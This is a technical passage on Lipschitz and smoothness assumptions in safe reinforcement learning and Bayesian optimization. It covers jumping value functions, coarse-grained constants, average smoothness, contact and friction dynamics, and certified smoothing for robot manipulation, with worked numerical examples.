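LoSBO's safety proof does not involve the kernel, so it also holds when the kernel is badly chosen. By contrast, SafeOpt became unsafe even with the correct norm when Fiedler and colleagues assumed that the function varied over distances four times longer than it did. The size of the effect is unclear, because the paper reports unsafe runs in 12.57% of all cases but only 9.43% for the worst function, and the two figures cannot both be right.

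LoSBO needs a bound E on the noise, but normally distributed noise has no upper bound, so E must come from knowledge of the sensor. Noise can also push the reading for a safe setting below the threshold and trigger a needless emergency stop. To prevent this, the experiments set E to twice the largest possible error, which makes the agent more cautious. LoSBO has not been proven to explore well, and it may fail to do so in some unusual cases.

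In the experiments, LoSBO also used a value of L computed from the true function. Its lack of unsafe runs therefore follows from the theorem and is not evidence that an engineer could have found L.

### Physical knowledge and its limits

Fiedler and colleagues find L easier to interpret than the RKHS norm. Mathematicians have many formulas for the norm, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case in which someone has used engineering knowledge to put a number on it. In a summary for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) name physical knowledge and detailed simulation as sources for L.

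Tokmak and colleagues object that estimating L is "similarly nontrivial" to estimating the RKHS norm, and that the noise bound is also unknown. The spike argument supports their objection for estimates from data, since a spike between measurements can raise the norm as easily as it can raise the slope.

For common kernels, anyone who can justify a bound on the norm can derive one on L from it, though it may be loose. With the kernel that Tokmak and colleagues use in most of their experiments, a norm of 5 limits the slope to about 87. A bound on L does not imply a bound on the norm. The cart's reward has L = 1, but its kink at the 0.8 metre mark makes its norm infinite for this kernel.

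Whether physics can be used to find a useful L depends on what the safety function measures and what the agent varies. If g is a robot's distance to the nearest wall and the agent varies the robot's position, then L is 1 in any room, because moving one metre changes the distance by at most one metre. For a car that brakes at a rate a from speed v, the stopping distance is v²/(2a), so its slope with respect to speed is v/a. At speeds up to 30 m/s and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the slope is at most 5 metres per m/s. On ice, with a deceleration of 1 m/s², it is at most 30 metres per m/s. To get L from this formula, the engineer has to know the lowest braking deceleration on any road the car will use.

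Simple physics is much less useful when the agent varies the settings of a controller and g is the resulting performance over a long run. The factor of 1.0001 is an example, and most applications of SafeOpt to robots are like this. A simulator removes the circularity because the engineer can try unsafe settings without harm. But the resulting constant describes the simulator, and the engineer usually estimates it from a finite number of simulated runs.

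Tokmak and colleagues propose estimating the norm from data instead. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise, computes their norms, and uses a value near the top of that list as its bound. The proof assumes that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. This assumption excludes most hidden spikes, because the generator rarely produces them. They acknowledge that nobody has access to the process that generates the true function, and that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about it.

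In a test on 200 functions, the method set the bound too low for only two, but the test functions came from a generator much like the method's own. The method also tuned a real pendulum over 30 trials without an accident. With the experiments' settings, the theorem guarantees a safe run with a probability of about 89%, which is modest for a system where a single failure is serious.

### When a wrong guess costs only reward

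When the goal is low regret, an agent can estimate L as it learns and tolerate large errors in the estimate. In a one-dimensional bandit problem, an agent that knows L can choose the best cell width and get a regret bound of about 2·L^(1/3)·T^(2/3) over T trials. A guess for L that is ten times too low makes the cells too wide and raises the bound by a factor of about 2.6, while a guess ten times too high raises it by about a fifth. In both cases the bound still grows as T^(2/3), so the average loss per trial goes to zero.

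Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu showed in 2011 that the agent can avoid even this loss. Their algorithm first spreads some trials evenly over the space, estimates L from the differences between neighbouring cells, and sets the cell width to match. Over enough trials, it achieves the best possible rate for a known L, including the dependence on L. The proof needs bounded second derivatives, which rule out arbitrarily narrow spikes. The initial trials would be unacceptable in a safety problem because they cover the whole space.

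Adapting to an unknown type of smoothness is harder. Locatelli and Carpentier proved in 2018 that no algorithm can achieve the best regret rate for every Hölder exponent α without further information. A function with a smaller α can have a taller peak in a region of the same width. To rule out such peaks, the agent has to spend many trials in regions that look poor, and those trials are wasted if the function is Lipschitz.

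In one dimension, the best regret rate is T^(2/3) for Lipschitz functions and T^(3/4) for functions with α = 1/2. An algorithm that achieves the T^(2/3) rate on Lipschitz functions must have regret of about T^(7/9) on some functions with α = 1/2. At a million trials, ignoring constants, that is about 1.5 times the regret of an algorithm designed for α = 1/2.

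## Rewards and value functions that jump

For some tasks, no Lipschitz constant L is large enough, because the value function jumps. This can happen even when the dynamics are smooth, and it usually does when the agent gets its reward for reaching a goal.

### A staircase in a river

*Coarse-Grained Smoothness for Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues, 2023; first released as a 2021 preprint) demonstrates this with the swimming task mentioned earlier. The state s is a swimmer's position between −1 and 1. At each step the swimmer makes a stroke a of at most a_max in either direction and the current carries it back by c, so the next position is s + a − c. The episode ends with a small reward at −1 or a larger one at 1. These dynamics are Lipschitz with L_P = 1, like the cart's.

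Suppose that the strongest stroke gains 0.1 per step against the current, the discount factor is 0.95, and the goal at 1 pays a reward of 1. If the other reward is small enough to ignore, the best policy always swims towards the goal at full strength, and

V*(s) = 0.95^n

where n is the number of steps to the goal, which is (1 − s)/0.1 rounded up. At s = 0.90 the swimmer needs one step, so the value is 0.95. Just to the left of 0.90 it needs two, and the value is 0.9025. The difference of 0.0475 remains however close together the two positions are. At a separation of 0.001 the slope is 47.5, and at a separation of one millionth it is 47,500, so L is infinite. The graph of V* is a staircase with a jump every 0.1.

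Gottesman and colleagues argue that the value function jumps in any deterministic task with continuous states if its episodes end with a reward at a goal. Just outside the region of states within one step of the goal, the reward arrives at least one step later than it does inside, so the value is at most γ times as high.

The value function can jump even without discounting or a jump in the reward. If every step gives a reward of −1 until the episode ends at the goal, the reward is constant, but V* is −n and drops by 1 at each boundary. A time limit can cause a larger jump. With a limit of ten steps and no discounting, the swimmer can reach the goal from 0 but not from −0.001, so the value falls from 1 to 0 between them. The cart's value function has no such jumps because its reward declines gradually with distance from the mark and its episodes do not end there.

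### What noise does to a jump

Random slips turn each jump into a steep slope. A slip can carry a swimmer just left of 0.90 to the goal in one step or make a swimmer just right of it miss, so the expected value changes gradually over a distance comparable to the size of the slips. For normally distributed slips with standard deviation σ, the steepest slope is about 0.4/σ times the height of the jump.

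Gottesman and colleagues added noise equal to 3% of the maximum stroke. With no current and a maximum stroke of 0.1, this gives σ = 0.003, and the jump in V* near the goal becomes a slope of about 6. The overall trend of V* there, ignoring the individual steps, has a slope of about 0.5, so the Lipschitz constant is now finite but about twelve times the slope of the trend.

### Distance as the agent travels it

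A limit on the height of the jumps follows if nearby states are also quick to travel between. Suppose that from any state the agent can reach any other state within a distance d_min in at most k steps. From the worse of two such states, it can then travel to the better one and continue with the best policy from there. If rewards are never negative, the two values differ by at most

(1 − γ^k) · (the higher of the two values)

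For the swimmer, d_min is 0.1 and k is 1, so the limit at s = 0.90 is 0.05 · 0.95 = 0.0475, which equals the height of the jump. Gottesman and colleagues also cover negative rewards and trips that sometimes fail.

They state the result for Q* with any two actions, but the argument works only for V*, because a bad first action can move the agent away from the goal. Without a current, a full stroke towards the goal from state 0.95 has value 0.95, while a full stroke away from it has value 0.95³, or about 0.857. Q* therefore differs by 0.093 between two actions in the same state.

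The maze example from the same paper depends on this link between distance and travel time. Suppose two points lie 0.02 apart on either side of a thin wall. One is a single step from the goal, and the other is 40 steps farther away, where each step has length 0.1. Their values are 0.95 and 0.12, so the slope in Euclidean distance is about 41, and it grows without limit as the wall gets thinner. If we keep the same task but measure distance along the shortest path, the points are about 4 apart and the slope is about 0.2.

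A metric based on travel requires knowing where the walls are, which may be what the agent has to learn. It also cannot describe one-way trips, such as a crash that ends the episode, because a metric assigns the same distance in both directions. The state just before a crash may be a millimetre from it, but the agent cannot travel back, so the limit on jumps does not apply at the boundary that matters most for safety.

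### Learning with a stand-in constant

An agent can still learn when the true L is infinite. In the experiment described earlier, Gottesman and colleagues tried values of L from 0.001 to 1,000, and the agent earned the most reward on this task with L set to about 1. That value is close to the steepest slope of the value function, ignoring the individual steps.

The staircase above suggests why. With L = 1,000, a measured value of 0.6 rules out a value of 1 only within a distance of 0.0004, so the agent would need about 2,500 well-placed visits to rule it out everywhere for a single stroke, and it had only 50 episodes. With L = 0.001, one low value implies almost the same low value everywhere, so the agent may settle for the small reward. With L = 1, the upper bound is too low near a jump, but by no more than 0.05, so the agent loses little reward.

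The task has only one state variable, and computing the right slope required the value function that the agent was supposed to learn.

### The coarse-grained constant

To make the idea precise, Gottesman and colleagues ignore pairs of points that are closer together than a chosen length α:

L_α = largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / d(x, x′) over all pairs with d(x, x′) ≥ α

For a bounded function, this quantity is at most the function's range divided by α, so it is finite even if the function jumps. The quantity never increases as α grows, and it approaches L as α goes to zero.

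If x is farther than α from a measured point x′, the usual rule holds with L_α in place of L. At a shorter distance d, the definition does not restrict the pair directly, and the bound needs a detour. Take a third point z on the line from x′ through x, a distance α beyond x. Then f(z) differs from f(x′) by at most L_α(d + α), and f(x) differs from f(z) by at most L_α · α. Adding the two gives

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L_α · (d + 2α)

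As d shrinks to zero, the right-hand side shrinks to 2αL_α, which is therefore the largest possible jump.

For the swimmer's value function, counting the goal itself as worth 1, the constants are as follows.

| α | L_α | αL_α | Limit on jumps, 2αL_α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.0975 | 0.195 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.53 |

A large α gives tight bounds far from the data and loose ones nearby, so Gottesman and colleagues suggest computing the bounds for several values of α and using the tightest at each point.

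They also prove that when α = d_min, L_α is at most 2δ/d_min, where δ is the limit on the difference between states within d_min of each other. For the swimmer this gives 2 · 0.05/0.1 = 1, close to the true value of 0.975. A designer who knows how far the agent moves in a step can therefore derive a usable constant.

Their claim that data can bound L_α from above, but not L, depends on a further condition in the theorem, which limits how much the function can change between neighbouring measurements. Without that limit, the spike argument still applies. On the track with the hidden dip, the readings at the centimetre marks give an estimate of zero for L_α, but its true value for α = 10 cm is 7 per metre, because g is 0.7 lower at the bottom of the dip.

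When L is finite but much larger than L_α, the coarse bounds mainly help early in learning. *Zooming for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (Touati, Ali Taiga and Bellemare, 2020) presents ZoomRL, another adaptive form of Q-learning. If L_α is at most half of L, using L_α in ZoomRL improves the regret bound for at least the first 2/(3α) episodes, which is about 7 episodes for α = 0.1 and 667 for α = 0.001. Afterwards the agent has data so close to every point that the ordinary Lipschitz bound may be tighter.

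### What the coarse bound costs a certificate

Gottesman and colleagues apply their bounds to exploration and do not discuss safety, but a consequence for certificates follows directly. Put L_α into the rule that certifies new states from tested ones. For a state x at a distance d of at most α from a tested state x′, the rule becomes

l(x′) − L_α · (d + 2α) ≥ b

The lower bound l(x′) must therefore exceed the threshold b by 2αL_α even right next to a tested state, where an ordinary Lipschitz certificate requires almost no margin.

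A tested state just over α away can be better evidence than a much closer one, because it needs a margin of only αL_α. The agent can use this by spacing its tests correctly, but no amount of testing brings the required margin below αL_α. If g exceeds b by less than αL_α everywhere, the agent cannot certify any untested state.

On the track with the hidden dip, αL_α is 0.1 · 7 = 0.7, while g never exceeds the threshold by more than 0.6, so with the correct constant the rule certifies no untested position on the metre. This is right at the dip and needlessly cautious almost everywhere else, but the rule's inputs don't include the dip's location.

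Choosing a smaller α does not eliminate the 2αL_α term, because L_α rises as fast as α falls. In the swimmer's table, 2αL_α never falls below 0.10, which is twice the height of the largest jump.

### An additive error

Touati and colleagues relax the Lipschitz condition differently. They assume that Q* is the sum of a function with Lipschitz constant L and an arbitrary error of at most ε in either direction. The values of two state-action pairs a distance D apart then differ by at most

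L · D + 2ε

The swimmer's staircase fits this description well. It stays within 0.025 of a smooth curve whose steepest slope is about 0.5.

ZoomRL needs no changes to handle the error, but its regret bound grows by a term of order HKε, where H is the number of steps per episode and K is the number of episodes. Because this term is proportional to K, the bound on average regret per episode no longer goes to zero as K grows. With ε = 0.025 and H = 20, Hε is 0.5. The guarantee is useful only if the error is small compared with the reward available in a single step. Gottesman and colleagues add that α specifies the distance over which the function may violate the Lipschitz condition, while ε does not.

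The additive error means that a safety certificate needs a margin of 2ε next to a tested state. For a function like the staircase, this margin is 0.05, which is less than the coarse bound requires. But 2ε can never be smaller than the largest jump. Any rule that allows a jump at an unknown location needs a margin at least as large as that jump, since it could be right beside the tested state.

### Smooth on average

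A function that is steep in only a few places may be easy to learn, although its Lipschitz constant reflects the steepest of them. *Functions with average smoothness* (Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich, 2020) defines the local slope at a point x as the largest slope between x and any other point. The Lipschitz constant is the maximum of these local slopes. The paper replaces this maximum with the average local slope over the distribution that generates the data.

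For a function that steps from 0 to 1 in the middle of an interval of length 1, the local slope at a distance u from the step is 1/u. If the data are uniform, the ordinary average of 1/u is infinite, although only just. Ashlagi and colleagues therefore also use a weak average, the largest value of

t · (probability that the local slope is at least t)

over all t. For the step this is 2, because the points with a slope of at least t lie within 1/t of the step on either side.

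Hanneke, Kontorovich and Kornowski (2023), in *Near-optimal learning with average Hölder smoothness*, show that an average constant can replace the worst-case one in learning rates. With noisy data, predicting a function of d variables with an average error η above the best possible takes about

L̄^d · η^(−(d+2))

samples, where L̄ is the ordinary average of the local slopes. This is the formula for Lipschitz bandits from earlier, with L̄ in place of L. They cover Hölder conditions too, which can bring jumps within reach. For the step function, the average with exponent 1/2 is finite, at about 2.8. The data must be independent draws from a fixed distribution, however, and a learning agent changes its distribution of states whenever it changes its policy.

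Average steepness is enough here because the error is also an average. If a function with values between 0 and 1 is steep only in a region with a probability of 1%, even completely wrong predictions there add at most 0.01 to the average error.

A certificate concerns particular states, and a construction by Hanneke and colleagues shows how little a function's average slope constrains its values at those states. One isolated point has almost all the probability, say 99%. The remaining 1% is spread evenly over several hundred points spaced 0.001 apart, and a separate coin flip sets the function to 0 or 1 at each of them. The local slope at these points is about 1,000, but the average slope is only about 10. If 0 means unsafe, about half of the rare points are unsafe, and testing one gives no information about its neighbours. The agent will visit these points often if its policy leads it into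 this region.

The weak average limits how often a certificate is invalid at a randomly drawn state. If the weak average is 2, at most 1% of states have a local slope of 200 or more, so a certificate with L = 200 is valid around a random state with a probability of at least 99%. But over 100 independent draws, the chance that at least one certificate is invalid can reach 63%. The bound also assumes random draws, whereas an agent expanding its safe set moves toward the edge of that set, where the function may be steepest.

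### Crash indicators and distances

The simplest safety signal is a crash indicator, which is 1 if the state is safe and 0 if the agent has crashed. This is the step function again, and none of these relaxations makes it usable in a certificate. For any threshold b above 0, a safe state exceeds the threshold by 1 − b, which is less than 1. The additive version needs a margin of at least 1, since the indicator jumps by 1. For the coarse-grained constant, a point at distance α from the jump differs by 1 from the value on one side of it, so L_α is about 1/α and the smallest possible margin, αL_α, is also 1. A safe test therefore certifies only the tested state, whatever α the designer chooses.

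With noisy dynamics, the agent can replace the indicator with the probability of a crash on the next step, which changes gradually with position. If the cart's wheels slip by 1 cm, this probability changes by at most 40 per metre. With a limit of 1% on the crash probability, the agent can certify only positions within a quarter of a millimetre of a known position, even if that position has no risk. The agent also needs about 300 trials without a crash to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%.

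A better replacement, where it is available, is the signed distance to the hazard, which is the distance to the hazard's boundary, positive outside the hazard and negative inside. It changes sign where the indicator jumps, but its Lipschitz constant is 1, like that of a robot's distance to the nearest wall. A single reading of 0.6 metres therefore guarantees that every position less than 0.6 metres away is safe.

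The replacement requires measuring the distance before contact. A laser scanner or a map can provide it for walls, while a bumper switch gives only the indicator. Many hazards have no such sensor. For a legged robot's falls, the unsafe set is a region in the space of all its joint angles and speeds. That region is unknown, so the distance to it is unknown too.

The distance must also account for motion. A car travelling at 30 m/s with a braking deceleration of 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop, so it cannot stop before a wall 60 metres away. The safety function should therefore be the clearance minus the stopping distance, here −15 metres. As in the earlier braking example, its Lipschitz constant depends on the brakes and the road. The formula also assumes that the car's motion does not jump, as it would if the car hit a kerb.

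## Contact, friction and switching

In the swimming task, the value function was discontinuous although the dynamics were smooth. When a robot touches things, the dynamics can also be discontinuous, in which case L_P is infinite whatever the reward is.

### Impacts, friction and switches

Suppose a controller reads a ball's height and velocity every 10 ms. The ball hits the floor at 3 m/s and rebounds at 2.4 m/s. A second ball falls one micrometre above the first, and the controller takes a reading between their impacts. One ball is then moving up at 2.4 m/s and the other down at 3 m/s, a difference of 5.4 m/s. The same difference can arise at arbitrarily small separations, so the dynamics have no finite Lipschitz constant L_P.

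On a flat floor the gap closes when the second ball lands, a third of a microsecond later, and the two balls then rise 0.8 micrometres apart. An edge can make the gap permanent. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a ball thrown at a wall, where a slightly low throw hits the wall and a slightly higher one flies over it.

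Friction causes a jump in how far an object moves when the push on it becomes just strong enough to make it slide. For example, a 1 kg block might have a friction coefficient of 0.5 at rest and 0.4 when sliding. A steady push of 4.90 N does not move it, but a steady push of 4.91 N moves it about 49 cm in the first second, because friction drops as soon as the block slides.

If both coefficients were 0.4, a push just above the threshold would barely move the block, and this jump would disappear. The friction force would still reverse abruptly whenever the block changed direction. But two blocks sliding at nearly the same speed would stop at nearly the same place, so the next state would remain a Lipschitz function of the current one. This kind of friction therefore violates the assumptions of theorems that require Lipschitz forces, but not of those that require only Lipschitz next states.

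A switching controller can make the policy discontinuous even when the dynamics are smooth. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left if it starts left of the centre line and on the right otherwise. If the robot responds smoothly to each command, L_P is finite and the bound on V* still holds. But the policy's constant L_π is infinite, and the grid check of Berkenkamp and colleagues requires a finite one. A switch inside the machine, as in an automatic gearbox, is part of the dynamics and can make L_P infinite.

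### Saturation

Motors have a maximum force, and a command above it has no further effect. Unlike a switch, this saturation is Lipschitz, with constant 1, because changing the command changes the force by the same amount below the limit and not at all above it. Saturation therefore never raises L_P, but it can leave the agent unable to recover.

In an unstable system, let the next state be 1.2x + u, where x is the current state and u is the agent's correction. If u can be at most 0.1 in either direction, the agent can hold the system at x = 0.5, because 1.2 · 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5. From any larger x, the excess over 0.5 grows by 20% at every step, even with the strongest correction. The Lipschitz constant in the state, L_P, is 1.2 with or without the limit on u, so a certificate also needs proof that the agent can still apply a large enough correction.

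### How long a failure takes

If this system fails at x = 1, it fails after 22 steps from an excess of 0.01, after 72 from an excess of 10^−6, and after 148 from an excess of 10^−12. Failure is inevitable from all these states, but the time to failure has no upper bound.

Lipschitz dynamics produce this pattern in general. Suppose the agent can just avoid failure from some state, along a trajectory that always stays at least a distance D from the failure states. If it starts a distance δ away and takes the same actions, the system stays within δ · e^(Lt) of that trajectory, where L is the constant of the dynamics per second. Failure therefore takes at least

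ln(D/δ) / L

seconds, which grows without limit as δ shrinks.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim et al., 2021) points out that predictions of infinitely long approaches to a state often contradict observation. The linear inverted pendulum, a common model for placing the feet of a walking robot, predicts that some unavoidable falls take infinitely many steps. Computations with the same and similar models show that a walker that can avoid falling can stop within two steps, which the paper says matches experience with real robots. Its other example is a honeybee that slows down in proportion to its remaining height as it lands. In this model the bee never touches down, but real bees do because they extend their legs and make contact at a height above zero.

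The mismatch matters for a common way of training safe behaviour, subtracting a penalty from the reward when the system fails. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty makes every optimal controller avoid failure wherever it can. Their proof assumes a maximum time T_f between the point where failure becomes inevitable and the failure itself, because discounting shrinks a distant penalty. The sufficient penalty grows as 1/γ^(T_f), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000. In continuous time, Lipschitz dynamics rule out a finite T_f, so extending the theorem to them would require a different proof.

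Massiani and colleagues consider Lipschitz models very useful for control, since a controller normally keeps the system well away from the point past which failure can't be avoided. But near that point, the models can overstate how much time is left. An engineer who used one to decide how late an emergency stop may come could therefore set it too late.

### Systems that fit

The Lipschitz assumption works well for systems that stay within a smooth operating range. An aircraft wing's lift coefficient rises almost linearly with the wing's angle to the airflow, by roughly 0.1 per degree. At the stall, typically around 15 degrees, the flow separates and the lift drops. A controller that keeps the angle below 10 degrees can use a small Lipschitz constant, but that constant may not hold at 16 degrees.

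Many process-control plants fit Lipschitz assumptions even better because they are slow and settle by themselves. If a heated tank loses its excess temperature with a time constant of ten minutes, any temperature difference shrinks by about 10% in one minute, so L_P is about 0.9 for a one-minute step. This holds until the dynamics switch, for instance when the liquid boils or a relief valve opens.

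In *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems*, Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) learn a motion from demonstrations, then add a correction that estimates disturbances and cancels them. They assume that the learned dynamics are locally Lipschitz, and explicitly restrict this assumption to a closed, bounded set of states that the system never leaves. A finite Lipschitz constant must exist on such a set. The correction method, L1 adaptive control, has flown on a Learjet and on a scale-model NASA aircraft. Those flights support its use within a bounded operating range, but Pathak and colleagues tested their own architecture only on handwriting motions.

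### An object near the edge of a table

Suppose a robot pushes an object across a table 75 cm high. Each action is a push of a chosen length, and the next state is where the object comes to rest. The object's centre of mass starts 20 cm from the edge. A push of 19.99 cm leaves it on the table, and a push of 20.01 cm sends it to the floor. The actions differ by 0.2 mm and the outcomes by at least 75 cm, a slope of at least 3,750. Two pushes a hundred times closer together, still on either side of 20 cm, give a slope of at least 375,000.

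As with the hidden dip, earlier data don't help predict the fall. An object slides the same way 1 cm from the table's edge as 15 cm from it, so a Lipschitz constant fitted to pushes in the middle of the table stays near 1 until the object falls.

If the robot knows where the edge is, it can use the signed distance from the object's centre to the edge as the safety function, and the dynamics only need to be smooth while that distance is positive. The robot must also allow for sliding after the pusher stops. An object moving at 0.5 m/s slides 4.2 cm if the friction coefficient is 0.3 and 6.4 cm if it is 0.2. An engineer who is sure that the coefficient is at least 0.2 can stop the pusher when the object is 6.4 cm short of the edge, which leaves a small margin. The jump beyond the edge then does not affect the certificate.

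### Stiff contact

Real contact always takes some time, because surfaces deform slightly and push back like very stiff springs. Physical systems are therefore arguably Lipschitz, but the constant may be too large to be useful.

Suppose a 1 kg mass is touching a surface that acts like a spring with a stiffness of 10^5 N/m. With position in metres and velocity in metres per second, the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is 10^5, because a metre of compression would cause an acceleration of 10^5 m/s². Treating 1 mm of compression as equivalent to 0.316 m/s, which has the same energy, lowers the constant to the square root of stiffness divided by mass, about 316 per second. No other weighting of position against velocity gives a lower value.

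Under the standard bound, the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most e^(316t) in t seconds, or about 24 over 10 ms.

Without damping, the mass oscillates, and on the energy scale its state moves around a circle. Two states in contact with the surface rotate together and stay the same distance apart, so the true factor is 1. A contact lasts half an oscillation, about 10 ms, and over that time the bound allows the distance to grow 23-fold. Over ten bounces, the contacts alone contribute a factor of about 4 × 10^13 to the bound. A stiffer spring has a higher Lipschitz constant but a shorter contact, so the factor per bounce is still 23.

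One could measure how fast two states move apart, rather than how fast their difference changes in any direction, but neither scale keeps this rate low in both contact and free flight. On the energy scale, the rate is zero during contact but can reach 158 per second in free flight, because a difference in velocity steadily changes the difference in position, which this scale weights heavily. In metres and metres per second, the rate is at most 0.5 per second in free flight but about 50,000 per second in contact.

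### Learning to predict a stiff contact

Stiffness also makes dynamics harder to learn. *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (Parmar, Halm and Posa, 2021) tests this by simulating a 10 cm cube thrown onto the ground. The simulations vary the contact stiffness and adjust the damping to keep the bounciness constant. The measurements contain noise of about a millimetre and a degree.

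| Setting | Stiffness per kg, N/(kg·m) | Constant on the energy scale | Deepest penetration | One-step error of the true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 100 | 10 per second | 40 mm | 0.003 |
| Medium | 300 | 17 per second | 26 mm | 0.011 |
| Hard | 2,500 | 50 per second | 12 mm | 0.084 |

The third column is the square root of the second. The hard cube's stiffness is close to the default in MuJoCo, the widely used simulator in the experiment. Yet even this cube sinks more than a centimetre into the ground. The spring in the example above is 40 times stiffer per kilogram.

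Parmar and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the cube's next velocity from its last 16 states, tuning the training settings separately for each stiffness. They then used the networks to predict 50 steps ahead, about a third of a second. Networks trained on 5,000 throws of the hard cube made larger errors than networks trained on 50 throws of the soft one.

Part of the difficulty is physical, because a small measurement error matters more when the contact is stiff. To measure this effect separately, the researchers ran the true simulator from the same noisy starting states. Over 50 steps, its average position error was 2.9% of the cube's width for the soft cube and 4.3% for the hard one. Stiffness therefore made the motion only moderately less predictable, but it increased the data needed at least a hundredfold.

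Increasing the training data from 50 to 5,000 throws reduced the gap between training and test error more than a hundredfold for the soft and medium cubes, but less than tenfold for the hard cube. Parmar and colleagues favour the explanation that neural networks tend to fit the smoothest function consistent with the data, while contact causes a nearly discontinuous change in motion. All three systems are Lipschitz, so a theorem that assumes only a finite Lipschitz constant covers them equally. The study used one passive object in simulation, and Parmar and colleagues suspect the effect could be larger for robots with more moving parts.

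### Slopes that miss the jump

Some simulators can compute derivatives, so a learning algorithm can calculate how a small change in the policy would change the reward. Suh and colleagues compared this method with the older method of randomly perturbing the actions and comparing the resulting rewards. Both aim to estimate the slope of the expected reward under random perturbations. Suh and colleagues prove that averaging the derivatives gives the right slope if the dynamics are locally Lipschitz and the rewards are smooth, while comparing rewards requires neither condition.

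When the dynamics have a jump, derivatives can be wrong without any sign of it. In the table example, each derivative before or beyond the edge shows only that a slightly longer push moves the object slightly farther. More samples do not help, because none of their derivatives includes the fall.

Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the method correct in principle but hardly changes it in practice. If the ramp is a thousandth as wide as the standard deviation of the perturbations, each sample has at most a 0.04% chance of landing on it. A batch of 100 samples misses the ramp at least 96% of the time, and when it does, the measured variance is zero.

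In one simulation by Suh and colleagues, the algorithm had to push one block into another over 200 steps. Derivatives worked better at a contact stiffness of 10, and comparing rewards worked better at 1,000. In another simulation, one object dragged a second along by friction. Derivatives gave faster progress at first, but performance then degraded because they did not reflect that the object could slide off. Suh and colleagues proposed mixing the two kinds of estimate and relying less on derivatives where the two disagree.

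Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these experiments and confirmed the errors at impacts and friction thresholds. The tolerance needed by the mixing rule ranged from 0.005 to 10^8, depending on the task. On two simulated walking robots with ground contact made 10 and 50 times stiffer than usual, the best method weighted the two estimates at each step by how much they varied between samples, with no test for jumps. In those tasks, erratic derivatives seem to have been a bigger problem than missed jumps. Both studies measure how well a policy learns in simulation, so neither shows how safe it would be on a real robot.

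### Treating each contact mode separately

A hybrid model divides the motion into modes, such as free flight, sticking and sliding, and uses a separate smooth model in each. The designer also specifies when the system changes mode and what happens to its state at that moment. For the bouncing ball, the change occurs at height zero and replaces a downward speed v with an upward speed 0.8v. Because the hybrid model includes this jump explicitly, a Lipschitz constant only has to describe the motion between jumps.

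The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) reports that a single smooth certificate often fails when the contact mode changes, and suggests using several Lyapunov functions or a certificate that takes the mode into account. Certification must also cover the changes between modes, because modes that are each stable on their own can be unstable when they alternate. For example, suppose one mode turns the state (x, y) into (2y, 0) and another turns it into (0, 2x). Either mode alone brings every state to (0, 0) within two steps. If they alternate, the state (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and keeps doubling.

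*Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) applies this approach to a robot hand, with modes for reaching, closing, holding and lifting. An indicator for each finger records whether that finger is touching the object, and the rules for changing mode depend on these indicators. Four modes are manageable because the task has a fixed order. In general, if each of n contact points can be in one of three states (separated, sticking or sliding), there are up to 3^n combinations. The eight corners of a cube give 6,561 combinations, although geometry rules many of them out.

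A guarantee of this kind involves no smoothing, and it holds for the real system if the modes, the conditions for switching between them and the effects of each switch are correct within stated errors. A robot that estimates a wall to be 1 cm farther away than it is will apply the free-flight model to a collision.

### Smoothing the contact

Another response is to smooth the jump by averaging over random noise, such as the slipping of the cart's wheels. The expected reward is then Lipschitz in the length of the intended push, so learning theorems can apply to it.

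This smoothing can favour cautious behaviour. In one example from Suh and colleagues, a ball has to hit a pivoting bar and transfer as much angular momentum as possible, but it misses the bar if it goes slightly too far. Following the gradient without noise pushes the throw past this limit. Adding noise moves the optimum safely inside the limit, because throws aimed close to it sometimes miss when perturbed.

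The guarantee then describes the noisy system, so it holds for the real robot only if the same noise is present during operation, not just during training. Even so, it concerns averages. For example, if the pushes have a random error with a standard deviation of 1 mm and the robot aims 3 mm short of the edge, about one object in 740 still falls.

One can also smooth the contact equations directly. A rigid contact exerts no force until the gap closes, so either the gap or the force is zero. Smoothed models instead set their product to a small constant. The pusher then exerts a slight force before it touches the object, which gives an optimizer a gradient toward contact. But this force is fictitious. Suppose the smoothing is strong enough to move an object by 1 mm in one step when the pusher just reaches it. A stationary pusher 10 mm away then moves the object by about 0.1 mm in the first step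 and 7 mm after a hundred steps, while the real object does not move.

Li and Chou (2026), in *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes*, bound this smoothing error and include it in the plan. They calculate how fast each contact force changes with the amount of smoothing, multiply that rate by that amount, and prove that the true error is between one and two times the result. In the simplest case, the factor is 2 when the pusher just reaches the object and approaches 1 far from it. The planner uses the smoothed model to find a motion. It then adds up the possible errors over time and chooses a feedback rule that keeps every resulting trajectory within the safety limits.

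Their guarantee therefore covers the original, unsmoothed contact model. That model is quasistatic: it treats objects as moving too slowly for their speed to matter, so it excludes the bouncing ball and the object that slides on after a push. The proof also assumes that the force at one contact does not affect the others. This is not exactly true in their tasks, but in a numerical check the bound held as long as the interaction was not too strong. They also smooth the corners of objects and leave the resulting error for future work. In tests ranging from pushing an object on a plane to turning a cube in a robot hand, the method violated safety limits less often than the alternatives. The method requires a model of the objects and their friction, which a learning agent may not have.

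### Learning where the boundaries are

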